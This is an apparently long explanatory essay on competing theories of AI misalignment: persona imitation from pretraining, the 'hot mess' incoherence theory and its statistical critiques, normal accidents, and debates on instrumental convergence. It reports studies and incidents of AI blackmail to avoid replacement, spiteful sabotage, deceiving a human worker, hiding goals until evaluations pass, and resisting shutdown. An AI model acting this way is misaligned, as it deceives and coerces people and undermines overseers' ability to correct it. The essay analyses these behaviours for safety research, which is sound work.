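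These episodes fit the theory well. The Copilot prompt strongly suggested the role of a tyrant, because the user complained that the law required people to worship the chatbot, and in fiction a tyrant would answer such a complaint. But the episodes are weak evidence of lasting motives, since Copilot's threats depended on a particular prompt. The chatbots also had no way to carry out a threat, whereas an agent can act. In early 2026, one published an attack on the reputation of a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

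### Whether stories change how models behave

If models learn how to behave from characters in text, changing the text should change the behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four versions of a small language model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first version learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same kind of text after documents that discussed AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the total, had been removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus computer-written articles, stories and textbook chapters, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face a high-stakes decision. These AIs chose badly in the texts used for one version and well in those used for the other.

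The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas, each with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the dilemmas. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents did not cover.

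| Training text | Bad choices, situations the added documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs that choose badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs that choose well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models behave worse, since removing it from the training data cut bad choices by nearly a third in one test set and nearly half in the other. Adding documents about bad AIs had a much smaller effect, raising the rate of bad choices by six percentage points in the situations they covered and not at all elsewhere. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and most of it lasted through further training. After the models were all trained in the same way as chat assistants and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with good examples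 chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%. The model with bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. Bad examples had a lasting effect when the researchers added them late in pretraining.

These models were far too small to carry out a plot, and picking one of two options is a crude test. It also measures selfishness more than malice, because the bad options were things like avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, which an indifferent AI would choose too.

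Other experiments have produced hostile characters from training data with no mention of hostility. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, from December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, including one answer, cited by Marks and colleagues, that the United States has 38 states. Betley's team also trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's, such as a liking for Wagner, and it adopted a Hitler persona. They trained another model only on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told in a prompt that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it switched to the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. A few clues were enough to evoke a character that the model had already learned about in pretraining.

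*Story Imprinting* (2026), from the research group Truthful AI, reports behavior closer to malice. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser starts to give subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. Afterwards, on problems the stories had not covered, the model gave harmful advice to rude users in 16% of test conversations and never to polite users. For example, it told one user whose kitchen circuit breaker kept tripping to bypass the breaker. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave rude users harmful advice 0.9% of the time. The behavior looks like spite from the outside, because hurting someone who has insulted it doesn't help an assistant achieve any goal.

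The same researchers tested which characters influence a model most. They gave helpful characters an odd habit, such as mentioning bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and gave dismissive characters a rival habit of mentioning crows. The model adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. In preliminary trials, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about humans. If ordinary training works the same way, a polite, competent adviser with a cruel streak may be a more dangerous influence than an openly hostile character like the Terminator.

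*Story Imprinting* also complicates the theory, because probably no familiar kind of person in the pretraining text responds to "don't" by mentioning bees. Training can evidently give a character new behaviour as well as select an existing character, so a model could have vices that people have not written about.

### Whether fiction caused Claude's blackmail

Anthropic has applied these ideas to Claude. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*: Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have encouraged blackmail by mistake, other training might have had this side effect, or the safety training might have left gaps in which the model fell back on expectations from pretraining.

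They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chats, but in the test the model was an agent with access to email. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of its usual character. Training a model on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, further reinforcement learning did not undo the benefit of such documents.

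Euronews (2026) reported Anthropic's conclusion that the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. The evidence for this is indirect, because training on stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail whatever its cause. A direct test would remove the stories about evil AIs from the pretraining data of a model as capable as Claude and see whether the blackmail disappeared. Tice and colleagues ran a small-scale version of this test, and their result makes Anthropic's explanation plausible. Even if that explanation is correct, the blackmail was not necessarily malicious, since the models' written reasoning often presented it as a way to keep serving the goal that the test had given them.

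### Playing a villain and having a villain's aims

Some people think such behaviour reveals nothing about motives. The Next Web (2026) suggested that the blackmail test resembled a familiar story about a cornered AI and that the model continued the story, which it could do without goals of its own.

Marks and colleagues discuss several views of how a model relates to the Assistant character it plays. One popular view pictures the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, which has alien aims and wears a friendly mask it could take off. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character as a program, and only the character has aims. Other views lie in between. A model might have a simple mechanism that switches between characters to keep users engaged, even if no single character has that aim. Or it might work more like a novelist, and write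 an Assistant who is sincerely helpful at first but becomes corrupt as the story develops, like the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*.

The observations so far do not settle whether the model has steady aims of its own. When Claude Opus 4.6 receives a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continues the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a pure predictor might. This counts against the model having such aims. But the Assistant's preferences can leak into text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss decides between an easy probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. It wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the version without assistant training usually gave the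 two results about equal chances.

Taking over the world would presumably require a long, consistent effort, so a hostile character would pose a takeover risk only if it lasted. One that disappears when the conversation changes can do only limited damage. Amodei expects models to become more consistent because longer tasks require it, and this would help a destructive character as much as a helpful one.

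Villains make up a small part of human writing, so they start with a low probability in the Bayesian formula. But that probability can rise quickly, as it did when a model learned to sabotage rude users from 100 of the 6,000 stories it was trained on. That result came from a short, concentrated round of extra training, and some of the other effects in *Story Imprinting* became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining.

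The characters that future models take as precedents may also include a higher share of villains. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger thinks the problem may get far worse once models see themselves as superhuman AIs, because the precedents for superhuman AIs in the pretraining text look much more negative.

Human writing also contains much kindness and restraint, and these seem to transfer at least as easily as hostility. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, good examples moved the model by 36 points and bad ones by 6. This is a good reason to doubt that training on human text is likely to produce malice, and Amodei doesn't claim that it is. But kindness alone would not remove the danger. The AI in Amodei's example that exterminates people for the sake of animals lacks restraint, but it could have been motivated by compassion.

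The theory may also become less accurate as training changes. Programs that learned chess and Go from scratch by reinforcement learning became superhuman without human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues accept that much more reinforcement learning could give language models aims that belong to no character, although they saw no sign during 2025 that the theory was becoming less useful. If the theory does fail, kind and cruel characters alike will lose their influence, and the case for expecting indifference will be stronger.

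### Giving models better characters to imitate

People who hold this view want developers to shape a model's character as well as reward its behaviour. Amodei compares this to a child learning from the virtues of fictional heroes. Anthropic has written a "constitution" that describes the values and personality it wants Claude to have. It trains models on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AIs that live up to it. About 12,000 of these stories show characters with something like good mental health, who set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations.

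The timing of such training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models studied documents about their intended character before they were trained on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values from them, depending on which documents they had studied beforehand.

Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to work better than only demonstrating it. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios much like the blackmail test, in which the AI always behaved well. This reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises someone facing an ethical dilemma. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account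 of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, while Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. But doing well on the test doesn't guarantee good character. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

Marks and colleagues add that developers should consider what a training task implies about the Assistant. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, unless the bullying was a part in a school play, in which case the child learns to act. So if a task might reward bad behaviour, developers can tell the model in advance that the behaviour is acceptable in that task. Marks and colleagues also recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, so that the model has less reason to portray it as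 resentful.

If a model's hostility comes from human writing, researchers have some hope of detecting it before it does harm. It should resemble human ambition, paranoia or resentment, and they have plenty of examples to help them recognise these traits inside the model. Amodei wants companies to look for such traits, monitor models in use and publish what they find. He supports laws requiring this disclosure because some companies won't do it voluntarily. Kutasov and colleagues, however, do not expect their methods for improving a model's character to stop it from learning to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating.

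## The view that AI failures will look like accidents

People who expect malice and people who expect indifference both picture an AI that steadily pursues a goal. Others expect capable AI systems to fail by doing things that serve no consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a research scientist at Google Brain, named this view in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*.

The essay challenges an assumption in the story of the paperclip machine. An AI that overthrew governments to make paperclips would have to be "supercoherent", meaning that it sticks to one goal more consistently than any person or institution does. Humans are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein observes that misbehaving language models are almost never pursuing a clear rival goal. They do something ill-conceived, and may do something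 else if the user rewords the prompt slightly. The essay therefore proposes that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. If so, AI failures would look more like industrial accidents than a conquest.

An incoherent AI aims at nothing in particular, so the people it harms are all bystanders, and the amount of harm depends on what it happens to control. Sohl-Dickstein found it reassuring that such an AI would show its faults at every stage of development, whereas an AI that coherently pursues the wrong goal might cooperate until that goal conflicts with ours.

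To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists, most of whom had worked on both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each one's behaviour fits pursuing a single fixed set of goals. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

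The raters agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein also warned that people may mistake complicated aims for incoherent ones. For example, a crow might be just as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of its reasons for acting.

A less coherent agent can also be more dangerous. The essay suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction of it that it applies coherently. With invented numbers, an agent with a capability of 10 and a coherent fraction of 0.9 scores 9, while one with a capability of 1,000 and a fraction of 0.5 scores 500. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on LessWrong, argued that we should ask how much influence a system has on its environment, since too much influence will kill people if it is directed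 towards an outcome they can't choose. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought that the essay depended on the false premise that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Humans have wiped out many species that were more coherent than us by the standards of this survey.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, in *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured coherence rather than relying on opinions about it. Sohl-Dickstein was a co-author, and most of the work took place in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

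They used a standard distinction from statistics. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a bias, and a scale that gives a different reading each time has variance. If you run an AI model many times on the same task, you can split its average squared error in the same way:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

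Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, as an AI with a fixed wrong goal might. A score of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a task is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a model passes with probability p. Its average score is p and the correct score is always 1, so its squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance of its score is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, which is the failure rate. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this sum, so it equals p, the success rate.

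| Success rate p | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The measure reflects the kind of failures a model has, not their number, so a model that always fails scores as perfectly coherent, while one that passes nine times in ten scores as incoherent.

### What the experiments found

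Hägele and colleagues tested leading models of summer 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from Alibaba. They collected at least 30 attempts at every question. The questions came from four sources:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Both are multiple-choice. The researchers varied the worked examples that came before each question as well as sampling repeatedly.
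- SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix real faults in software. The researchers used 500 tasks and scored each run by how many automatic tests the repaired program passed.
- Safety questions that ask, for instance, whether a model would accept being switched off or having its goals changed.
- A toy problem, in which small neural networks learned to imitate a program that walks step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical valley.

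In all of these settings, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

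Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long one of the Qwen3 models reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' errors in the groups with short reasoning, but somewhat more incoherent in the group with the longest reasoning. The pattern was similar for Google's Gemma 3 models, while the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size in the group with the longest reasoning.

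The toy problem gave a clearer result. The networks had from about 47,000 to 5 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Each network took 2,048 steps, choosing each one based on where its last step had left it. Larger networks ended up closer to the right place, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

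In a test with o4-mini on GPQA, averaging several attempts (ensembling) made errors more coherent. Averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. If a model's squared bias and variance are both 0.25, averaging ten attempts lowers its error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. This works for exam questions, but not for tasks such as running a power station, which can't be repeated and averaged.

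### How much of this is arithmetic

If error-incoherence equals the success rate, better models may score as more incoherent because they fail less often. This is what happens on a single pass-or-fail task. On a set of tasks, it depends on which ones the model improves at. Take a model that always fails one task and passes another half the time. Its total variance is 0.25 and its total error is 1.5, so its error-incoherence is about 0.17. The score falls to 0 if the model learns to pass the second task every time, but rises to 0.5 if it instead learns to pass the first task half the time.

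This could account for much of the mixed result about model size. On easy questions, a larger model may stop making occasional slips, leaving only the mistakes it makes every time. On hard questions, it may sometimes be right where a smaller model never was. Error-incoherence would then fall on easy questions and rise on hard ones, and we would learn nothing about whether larger models have steadier aims.

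But the same arithmetic does not explain the finding about length. Models are less accurate on the multiple-choice questions that make them reason longer, so if accuracy alone determined coherence, their errors on those questions should be more coherent. Hägele and colleagues found that those errors were less coherent. When the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, accuracy hardly differed.

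The multiple-choice results also use a different measure, so the equation with p does not carry over exactly. Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models for a probability for each option, and measured error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another. Accuracy can still affect the score. Suppose a model picks a single letter each time, choosing the right one 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time. Practically all of its error counts as variance under this measure, because the right letter is its most common answer. If a wrong letter were the most common, part of the error would count as bias.

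In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the raw data from the original 2026 paper. They report that its measure sometimes conflicts with ordinary intuition about consistency, and that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend in the same data. They overstate the original paper's finding when they describe it as claiming that coherence declines with model size. Still, their reanalysis is a good reason not to rely on the results about size at all.

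The finding about length has a rival explanation too. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, points out that a short argument may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a longer argument can make more of them look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. This is a reasonable worry about multiple-choice exams, but it is less convincing for SWE-bench and the toy problem, where there is no list of options and an early mistake can throw off everything that follows. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it.

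### Whether errors on tests reveal goals

A model can make the same error consistently without pursuing a bad goal, just as a student can always forget to carry the one. Most of the errors in these experiments are of this kind, since a model that gives the same wrong answer about chemistry thirty times has probably misunderstood the chemistry. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) makes this point about the toy problem, where the smallest networks stopped short of the goal because they could not reach it, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing a different one. Their bias is therefore a poor stand-in for the misaligned goals that people worry about.

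RobertM also objected to using a ratio. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it would almost never fail. RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue a goal against our interests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because any bad goal the model did pursue would probably differ from one copy to another and from one moment to the next. That would weaken Amodei's worry that the same fault could appear in many systems at once. However, the reply depends on the tests having measured the behaviour that matters, and a model waiting for an opportunity would behave well in them.

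The two also disagreed about deception. RobertM objected that the paper assumes AIs won't hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the framework easily covers an AI that does, because it consistently brings about an outcome we don't want, which makes its failures mostly bias. This is correct by definition, but the failures would show up as bias only once the AI had begun to act on its aims. Until then, it would make the same small, scattered errors as other capable models.

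Variation can also be deliberate. Another commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, so 30 recordings of the same hand would show different moves made with the same aim.

The best defence of the paper came from David Johnston, in a comment on the same post. In Yudkowsky's picture, an AI becomes very good at achieving things in general before training has fixed its goal. Such an AI should fail consistently, because it can pursue its goal effectively and has no reason to leave the outcome to chance. It also couldn't pick a new goal at random every day, or it would keep undoing its own work. Inconsistent failures in powerful models would therefore count against Yudkowsky's picture. Johnston nevertheless described the existing results as extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will tend towards confusion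 instead of scheming. That seems right, because exams reveal little about a model's goals.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model produces one word or action after another, and almost none of the ways this process could unfold make steady progress towards a fixed goal. RobertM replied, with help from Claude, that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training achieves that. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was the point, because developers have to work for every property they want, including steady pursuit of a goal and pursuit of the right goal, and we don't know which they will achieve first.

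AI companies are certainly working toward the first. They want agents that can stay on a task for days, which is why Amodei expects coherence to grow with capability. The agents that coordinated with one another in July 2026 are a counterexample to any strong version of the hot mess theory. Sohl-Dickstein answers that companies are reducing total error without paying particular attention to its composition, so a model could become far more reliable and still fail erratically when it does fail. But this leaves open how much a very reliable model could do in pursuit of a wrong goal before it made an erratic mistake.

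After the criticism, a co-author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The co-author noted that other kinds of coherence also matter for safety, such as whether the errors within a single long attempt all push in the same direction, which the experiments did not measure. An agent that settled on a different harmful plan in each of 30 runs would look incoherent, even if it carried out each plan single-mindedly. Sohl-Dickstein called parts of the original blog post sloppy, apologised, and revised it, but stood by the paper.

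### Asking models about themselves

The safety questions bear more directly on motives than the exams do. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They picked this example because its answers were among the most variable. If the model had a firm wish to survive, or a firm willingness to be switched off, we would expect more consistent answers.

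Graham and colleagues point out that even a perfectly coherent agent may answer the same question differently if the question is ambiguous or the agent has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 short questions designed to rule out both causes. One asks what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. Another asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once.

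Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some much newer than those in the 2026 paper, took an average of only 1.06 positions per question. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in earlier tests came from the questions. It does not contradict the finding about length, because answering a short question is very different from working on a task for hours. Graham and colleagues warn that their test catches only glaring contradictions, so a good score does not prove that a model is coherent.

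Models that researchers had deliberately corrupted were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, the standard example of emergent misalignment, took about 2.4 positions per question. Asked about unintended goals, it sometimes professed a desire for power and sometimes a wish to improve the world by breaking rules. The model that had learned to present itself as Hitler was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" These models are among the main evidence that a hostile persona can take over a language model, but they look more like models in which villainous ideas keep surfacing than like stable villains. Mixing harmless data into the training of two other models, which had learned a political slant, restored their consistency. The confusion may therefore come from narrow training, and might not affect a hostile character that a model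 acquired in another way.

Evidence about models' preferences is also divided. Graham and colleagues cite Mantas Mazeika's team, which found that a single set of preferences explains larger models' choices better than smaller models', and Elena Ajayi's team, which found that these preferences often don't hold under small changes. A model that chooses A over B should also choose an improved version of A over B, but models at every level of capability often don't.

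### Accidents in which every part works as intended

Hägele and colleagues illustrate their prediction with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Real industrial accidents are rarely caused by someone behaving so erratically. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained many of them without assuming that anyone had.

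Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. In March 1979, a relief valve at the plant stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went off, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. It meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Their instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, which they had been trained to avoid, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor's core melted. The operators were consistently pursuing a sensible goal, but with false beliefs about the state of the machine.

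Perrow thought that two features make such accidents likely. One is complexity, which means that parts of a system affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot follow. The other is tight coupling, which means that each event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely disrupts the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both features. Perrow considered serious accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely.

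Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Large groups of AI agents could have both of Perrow's features. They can pass work to one another faster than people can read it, and each may act on another's output without checking it. Such a network could do great damage even if every agent had low error-incoherence and followed its instructions. Perrow's theory therefore gives a reason to expect accidents that doesn't depend on the hot mess theory and would still apply if AIs were found to be growing more coherent.

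Other researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air-traffic control replied that some complex, tightly coupled organisations have excellent safety records because they train constantly and have backups. Perrow himself did not blame every disaster on complexity. He blamed the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, on a company that had let its safety systems decay. Calling a disaster like that an "accident" hides recklessness, which was Krueger's complaint about the word in debates on AI.

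Accidents of this kind can kill many people, but they are unlikely to lead to a takeover, which would need a sustained effort. Sohl-Dickstein made a similar distinction, associating existential risk from misaligned AI with coherent pursuit of a wrong goal. The distinction is less reliable if people give AI systems control of weapons or of services that whole countries depend on, because a single accident could then do irreversible damage.

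### What the authors would work on

Hägele and colleagues mainly recommend research on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals, rather than on making AI less erratic. They reason that bias has two sources. A model may depart from the goal that its training rewards, or the training may reward something other than what the developers wanted. They think the second source hardly affected their tests, because those tests had clear right answers. As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias should both shrink, so more of the remaining errors will come from goals that developers chose badly.

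An AI with a badly chosen goal could pursue it competently and consistently. Any harm it did would be the instrumental or collateral harm that Bostrom and Omohundro described, not an accident like the meltdown caused by French poetry. The authors' prediction of accidents therefore covers only goals that nobody trained for. They expect less danger from an AI that secretly develops its own goal, and want researchers to spend relatively less effort on constraining a perfect optimiser with such a goal. RobertM objected that this advice rests on the results about size, which are too weak to support it. The case for studying reward hacking doesn't depend on those results.

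If Perrow is right, some of the remedies lie outside the model. Engineers can loosen the coupling by adding delays, limits on what each agent can access, and ways to undo its actions. A commenter on RobertM's post recommended STPA, a safety engineering method for finding dangerous interactions between parts even when no part has failed. Being able to undo actions would also help with incoherence, because an agent could then correct its errors, much as averaging several answers corrects errors in an exam.

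In a 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein also argued that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, people should worry more about AI that competently pursues the wrong goal. The two may already be rising together on the conventional measures that Graham and colleagues applied to the 2026 data.

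## The view that more capable AI would do less needless damage

The hot mess theory predicts that AI systems will keep blundering as they become more intelligent. Others expect more capable AI to be less destructive. One argument is that an AI that understands the world well enough to do great harm will also understand what people want, so it won't act against their wishes by mistake. The other is that needless harm wastes resources, so a capable agent will avoid it even if it cares nothing for the victims.

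### Understanding what people want

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the argument from understanding in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and condensed it in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He was answering stories in which an AI takes an order too literally. For example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips.

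Pinker thinks these stories are self-refuting. They require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but can't work out what an order meant. In his view, intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and to work out what a speaker intends. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling a machine that makes paperclips and is oblivious to every other goal "artificially stupid".

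Pinker was right to expect more capable AI to understand what people mean by their instructions. His example of absurd literalness is a robot in a television comedy that hears "Kill the light" and shoots the lamp. Current language models rarely make that kind of mistake, and GPT-4o could explain to Thorstad what was wrong with giving people tumours to find a cure for cancer. Better understanding should therefore prevent many accidents, because an agent would foresee harm that it would otherwise have missed. An AI that knows there are people below a dam will not drown them by mistake, but it may still open the gates if it gives too little weight to their lives.

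Rob Bensinger's reply to this kind of argument has become a slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care." He pointed out that when a wish goes wrong in a story, the genie may have understood it perfectly and had other aims, though we assume it was stupid, weak or spiteful. Developers also can't use an AI's superhuman understanding to choose its aims, because they have to give it those aims before it is clever enough to advise them. Later it can work out exactly what they should have done, but it has no reason to change its aims to match.

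Another of Pinker's arguments supports Bensinger. Pinker says that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation, because goals are separate from the intelligence that serves them, a claim close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He imagines clever machines that think like the shmoos, cartoon creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat. But the same separation means that a brilliant machine may have only one goal and nothing to balance against it. Pinker can call such a machine stupid, but that only redefines the word, and the machine would be just as good at achieving its goal.

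Bensinger had in mind an AI whose goals programmers write in code. Language models already have ideas of kindness and honesty from pretraining, and later training can build on them. This largely answers Bensinger's point about timing, but a model can still understand people without sharing their aims. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, gives two examples. GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a test that keeps out robots, and when the worker asked why, it pretended to be blind. In an experiment, a version of Claude decided to hide an unwanted goal until it had passed its evaluations. Both models used their understanding of people to deceive them. But Anthropic had deliberately made that version of Claude misaligned, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training has this result.

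### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people overestimate the risk of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. Intelligence does not produce that drive, they wrote, "any more than horns do". LeCun cited orangutans as evidence, since they are clever but not social, and do not try to dominate one another. Pinker similarly thinks that humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate rivals because both evolved through natural selection, which is competitive.

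This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would want power simply because it was clever, but Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that an AI would seek power because power is useful. The mathematician Häggström (2019) complained that minutes after he explained this distinction in a debate with Pinker, Pinker raised an objection that the explanation had already answered. Häggström thought Pinker's book was no better on the subject.

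The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point to LeCun in a Facebook discussion, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that "switches off" the human first. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, leaving the human alone gives the robot an expected reward of 0.99, and pressing the button gives it 1. Pressing the button is the better choice however small the chance of being switched off, and the robot needs no hatred, ambition or survival instinct to make it.

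LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. He said developers would include a penalty for hurting people. If the robot counted harming the human as a loss of 0.5, pressing the button would be worth only 0.5, and it would leave the human alone. Zador objected instead that other humans might retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 2% chance that someone would destroy the robot before it got the coffee, pressing would be worth 0.98, and the robot would again do better leaving the human alone.

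Russell said that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He was right that a harmless goal can be enough to motivate killing, but LeCun and Zador were asking whether real machines would face the choice he described, and his example cannot settle that. Alexander Turner, who proved the theorems about power that Thorstad criticises, made a similar complaint about both sides. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, which he wrote as TurnTrout, he said that they should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a machine learns to seek it.

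Much of the discussion was about whether developers would give machines the right penalties. Russell pointed out that Facebook had trained its system to maximise clicks, which turned out to be the wrong objective for something that reaches billions of people. LeCun replied that the company had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective, as people do with any new technology. Changing the objective works if people notice the harm in time and the machine lets them correct it. But if Omohundro is right, an AI would try to protect its present objective from such changes. LeCun also suggested building a second AI specifically to stop the first. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, took Russell to be worried that the second AI might have the wrong objective too.

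Russell's best example against the argument from understanding was the fossil-fuel companies, which he said had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and had campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. They understood the harm but made money by ignoring it. Pinker's conclusion requires a reason to think that an AI that learns what people want will also come to want it. Pinker doesn't give one, although the experiment in which Tice and colleagues trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs suggests that training might have this effect.

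### Why needless harm is expensive

The argument that harm is wasteful applies even to an agent that is indifferent to people. War destroys things the agent could have used, provokes resistance, and ends trade with the victims. Harming people therefore lowers G in the formula G + wH, so an agent will avoid it even if w is zero.

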